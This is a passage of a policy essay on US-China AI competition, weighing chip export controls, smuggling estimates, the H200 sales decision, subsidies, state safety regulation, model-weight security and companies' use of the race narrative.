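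The controls have clearly limited China's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI chips, measured by computing power, a share that had fallen over time. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds an estimate of smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The table's unit is Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

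| Chips included | Equivalent number of H100s | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally or made in China (Epoch AI) | About 1.2 million | Just over 5% |
| Chips smuggled into China (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | About 3% |
| All chips that Chinese companies can use, including rented ones (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | About 14% |

Epoch AI's researchers used two methods to estimate chip smuggling to China. They started with court cases and news reports, which together allege that smugglers diverted almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia equipment to a front company that passed it on to China. After adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling, the researchers estimated a total of about 530,000. For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of dealers in China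 by the amount each probably sold, which gave about 700,000.

The result depends heavily on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI computing power. On the central estimate they supplied about a third, which is a serious leak but still leaves China far behind.

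China is also replacing American chips with its own. According to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, about 530,000 fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, an increase of at most 270,000, which made up for at most about half of Nvidia's decline. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese chips now have more than half of the market, though Nvidia still leads in training frontier models.

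Huawei is further behind Nvidia in total computing power than in the number of chips it makes. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the power of Nvidia's B300, so its total output of computing power would be around 25 times smaller. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until at least 2030, mainly because it can't get the machines that print the densest chips. Other estimates of the gap are larger. David Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, cites one that puts Huawei's output at 1 to 2 per cent of America's.

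Sacks has argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips, because refusing to sell them gives China a reason to build its own. This is a fair objection to controls on chips, but it doesn't apply in the same way to controls on chipmaking machines. Chip controls send Nvidia's Chinese customers to Huawei, but a lack of foreign machines and memory limits how many of them Huawei can serve. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output of computing power at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and suggests that without foreign memory this could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028. Extra customers are of limited use to Huawei at that scale, but they give investors a reason to finance Chinese chipmaking machines, so controls that work this decade could leave America with less leverage in the next.

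Chip controls benefit American security mainly by limiting how many copies of its models China can run and how many experiments it can run to improve them, because they have had less effect on the models' quality.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful AI chip but not the company's best, to approved customers in China. The government would take a 25 per cent cut. He gave commercial reasons for the decision. TRT World's *Trump says US will allow Nvidia H200 AI chip shipments to China* (2025) quotes him as saying the policy would "support American Jobs, strengthen US Manufacturing, and benefit American Taxpayers".

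In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, said it would consider applications to sell H200 chips to China case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, according to the law firm Covington (2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they entered the country as imports, and Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on them. Taxing them as imports avoided the American constitution's ban on export taxes.

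Few chips reached China at first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that he had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

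Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the three months to 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Kress gave no reason. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said national security was changing the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

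The commercial and strategic cases conflict here. A government that wanted income should have sold China as many H200s as it would take, but one that feared Chinese military power should have sold few or none. The income turned out to be small, since a quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, or less than two dollars per American.

The possible harm to security was larger. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. An H200 can do about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the waiting H200s had nearly as much computing power as all the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

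In principle, a fee could reconcile the two cases. Economists often recommend taxing a product by the amount of harm its sale does to other people. A 25 per cent fee would be right if each chip damaged American security by about a quarter of its price. If China could easily buy a similar chip elsewhere, the harm would be close to zero and there would be no security reason for a fee. If the chip would help China win a battle, no plausible fee would be high enough. The actual fee was the same for every approved customer, whether the company recommended videos or worked for the army.

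The episode also weakens Krishnan's argument that selling American chips would take business from Huawei, because Beijing limited what Chinese companies could buy.

### Selling AI to other countries

For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The two cases agree more often about sales of American technology abroad. If a Brazilian company buys American chips, Nvidia earns a profit and Huawei loses a customer. The United States may also gain some leverage over Brazil, especially if American companies run the computers.

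Chip sales to other countries can also supply China when the buyer passes on the chips or their computing power, as smugglers in Malaysia appear to have done. Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, generally without breaking the law. Technopolis News reports that critics trace as much as 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China. If they are right, some sales that looked like American success in other countries were really sales to Chinese users.

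The rule of November 2026 is meant to stop this. BIS (2026) said it was committed to promoting American technology around the world while preventing uses that threaten national security. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the work between them.

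Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers might divert them. But sales to companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports them. Amazon could therefore install chips in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian company could.

This makes diversion less likely and keeps more of the computers under American control, which serves the strategic case. It also gives Brazil and the others a reason to worry about depending on America, and perhaps to buy from Huawei when it has chips to spare. A customer that owns its data center is harder to coerce but may be happier to keep buying American chips. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it is too early to know how buyers will respond.

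### Subsidies for chip plants and data centers

The strategic case for subsidising chip plants is that they provide insurance. Most of the world's best AI chips come from Taiwan, and a war or blockade there would cut off the supply. Suppose such a crisis has a 2 per cent chance each year and would cost the United States $1 trillion, and that plants at home would prevent a quarter of the loss. The insurance would then be worth $5 billion a year. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for building and equipping plants. On these invented figures, that would be a reasonable price if the plants stayed useful for about ten years.

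Private companies have little reason to buy this insurance, because most of the benefit would go to others. The argument depends on the plants working when Taiwan's can't. A factory in Arizona would provide little protection if it sent its chips to Asia for packaging or made only older chips. The argument doesn't require America to be ahead of China in AI, so someone who rejects the idea of a race could still accept it.

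The commercial case for these plants is weaker because subsidizing them raises the same problems of cost and retaliation as subsidizing Airbus and Boeing.

Data centers need public money even less, because AI companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. Suppose companies would build nine data centers at $10 billion each without help, and a 10 per cent subsidy persuades them to build a tenth. The government pays $1 billion toward each of the ten. The total is $10 billion, the full price of the one extra data center, which the company still owns.

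Faster permits cost taxpayers little, so they are easier to defend, as long as officials still check the effects on neighbours and the electricity supply. The strategic case supports public spending on a few secure data centers for military and intelligence work, because ordinary customers would not pay for the protection these centers need.

### Safety rules and state laws

The argument for lighter regulation relies on the haste premise. Sacks has argued that America could lose the race if its companies must obey many different state laws, and Vance told the Paris summit that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the measure did not become law.

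In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that nations are competing, then asks whether removing safety rules would make any of them safer. Removing the rules would do so only if a faster country gained a lasting lead, if safety rules seriously slowed it down, and if the extra speed brought more security than the rules would have provided. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false.

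Abiri argues that leads don't last, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Public test scores can understate the American lead, but rivals do soon match each advance, so a rule that delays one model by a few weeks has little effect on the balance of power.

Abiri cites research on environmental regulation, which generally found that rules had small effects on competitiveness and sometimes encouraged cleaner inventions. This shows that rules don't have to ruin an industry, but it is weaker evidence about AI, where companies improve their products much faster than carmakers do and a delay could hurt them more.

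A rule's effect on America's lead depends largely on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose America leads China by seven months. If every American company has to test new models for four weeks before releasing them, the lead in public models falls to about six months and stays there, because researchers can work on the next model during the tests. If a rule slows research itself by 10 per cent, America loses more than a month of progress every year, and China would catch up in about six years if its own pace did not change.

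California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies to run safety tests before releasing powerful models. Such testing mostly delays releases. The armed forces could still have access to a model during the tests, so the delay might not affect national security.

Sacks's argument about differences between state laws is stronger. If California and Texas demand different tests for the same danger, companies do the work twice without making anyone safer. Small companies with few lawyers would suffer most. But Congress could solve this by passing one national safety law. The House's measure would have blocked state rules without replacing them. And many state laws, such as those on hiring software or children's use of chatbots, have little to do with the military balance, whatever their merits.

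Abiri's strongest objection is that deregulation can damage security. In the near term, AI without safety checks would be more useful to hackers and propagandists. Later, it could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually governments might build systems they couldn't control. An American company's unsafe model can harm Americans whether or not China has a better one. Some of these dangers are uncertain, but a government that takes the strategic case seriously has to weigh them alongside the danger from China.

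### Measures that serve security directly

If the purpose is security, a government can protect the lead it already has. An AI model's abilities are stored in its *weights*, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Suppose better protection would slow a company's research by 5 per cent, or about 0.6 months a year, but cut the yearly chance of a theft from 20 to 10 per cent. If a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead, the protection would save an average of 0.7 months a year, more than the 0.6 months lost. It would then be worth having even for someone who cares only about staying ahead, and it would also help keep the model from criminals.

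In January 2025, the Biden administration placed export controls on the most advanced model weights. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the part covering weights. Export controls mainly affect companies that send weights abroad openly, so the change matters less than how well companies guard their computers.

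Governments can also use AI to find and repair security flaws in power grids, hospitals and military networks. Those repairs protect against Russia, North Korea and criminals as well as China, and they would still be useful if China turned out not to be racing.

Military purchasing also fits the strategic case, if the armed forces buy things that work in the field. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. The 2024 figure is less than Nvidia received from China for H200s and similar chips in a single quarter of 2026. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country which best integrates new technology into warfare would win. This is more plausible than the claim that the country with the best model will win. But Scale AI sold such services and won a Pentagon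 deal worth $249 million, so Congress had reason to ask for tests of what the government was buying.

### How companies use the race story

Krugman warned in his 1994 essay that an obsession with competitiveness could lead to wasted public money, protectionism and trade wars, and bad policy on subjects that have little to do with trade. His example of such a subject was health reform, which Clinton entrusted to Ira Magaziner, who had made his name writing about competitiveness. AI policy carries the same risks. Governments could subsidise data centers that companies would build anyway, keep cheap Chinese models from businesses that could use them safely, or decide questions of copyright and child safety by asking what would beat China.

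The AI news site Transformer has collected evidence that companies encourage this. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned senators that restrictions on facial recognition could make America fall behind China. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 proposals to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to argue for faster data center construction, more government use of AI and fewer copyright restrictions. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called it an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done.

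Some of these claims seem to have been untrue. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a vast project to build AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch". More recently, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies its founders think would help China.

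Companies also use the story of an AI race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology, which would increase Nvidia's sales. Each describes the race in the way that suits its business, so a government can't choose between these policies just by believing that there is a race.

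Critics of the race also have interests and connections. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The foundation has close links with Anthropic and also funded think tanks that helped shape Biden's China policy. The article's author took part in the research it relies on. None of this makes the article's examples false, and readers can check many of them in public records.

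The same standard has to apply to the companies. Suppose OpenAI would warn about China 90 per cent of the time whether or not the danger was real. Its warning then gives you no reason to become more or less worried, and you need other evidence, such as government tests of Chinese models or counts of Chinese chips. A statement against the speaker's interest is more informative. For example, Amodei's call to slow down could reduce Anthropic's sales, which is some reason to think that he believes in the danger, though he could still be wrong about it.
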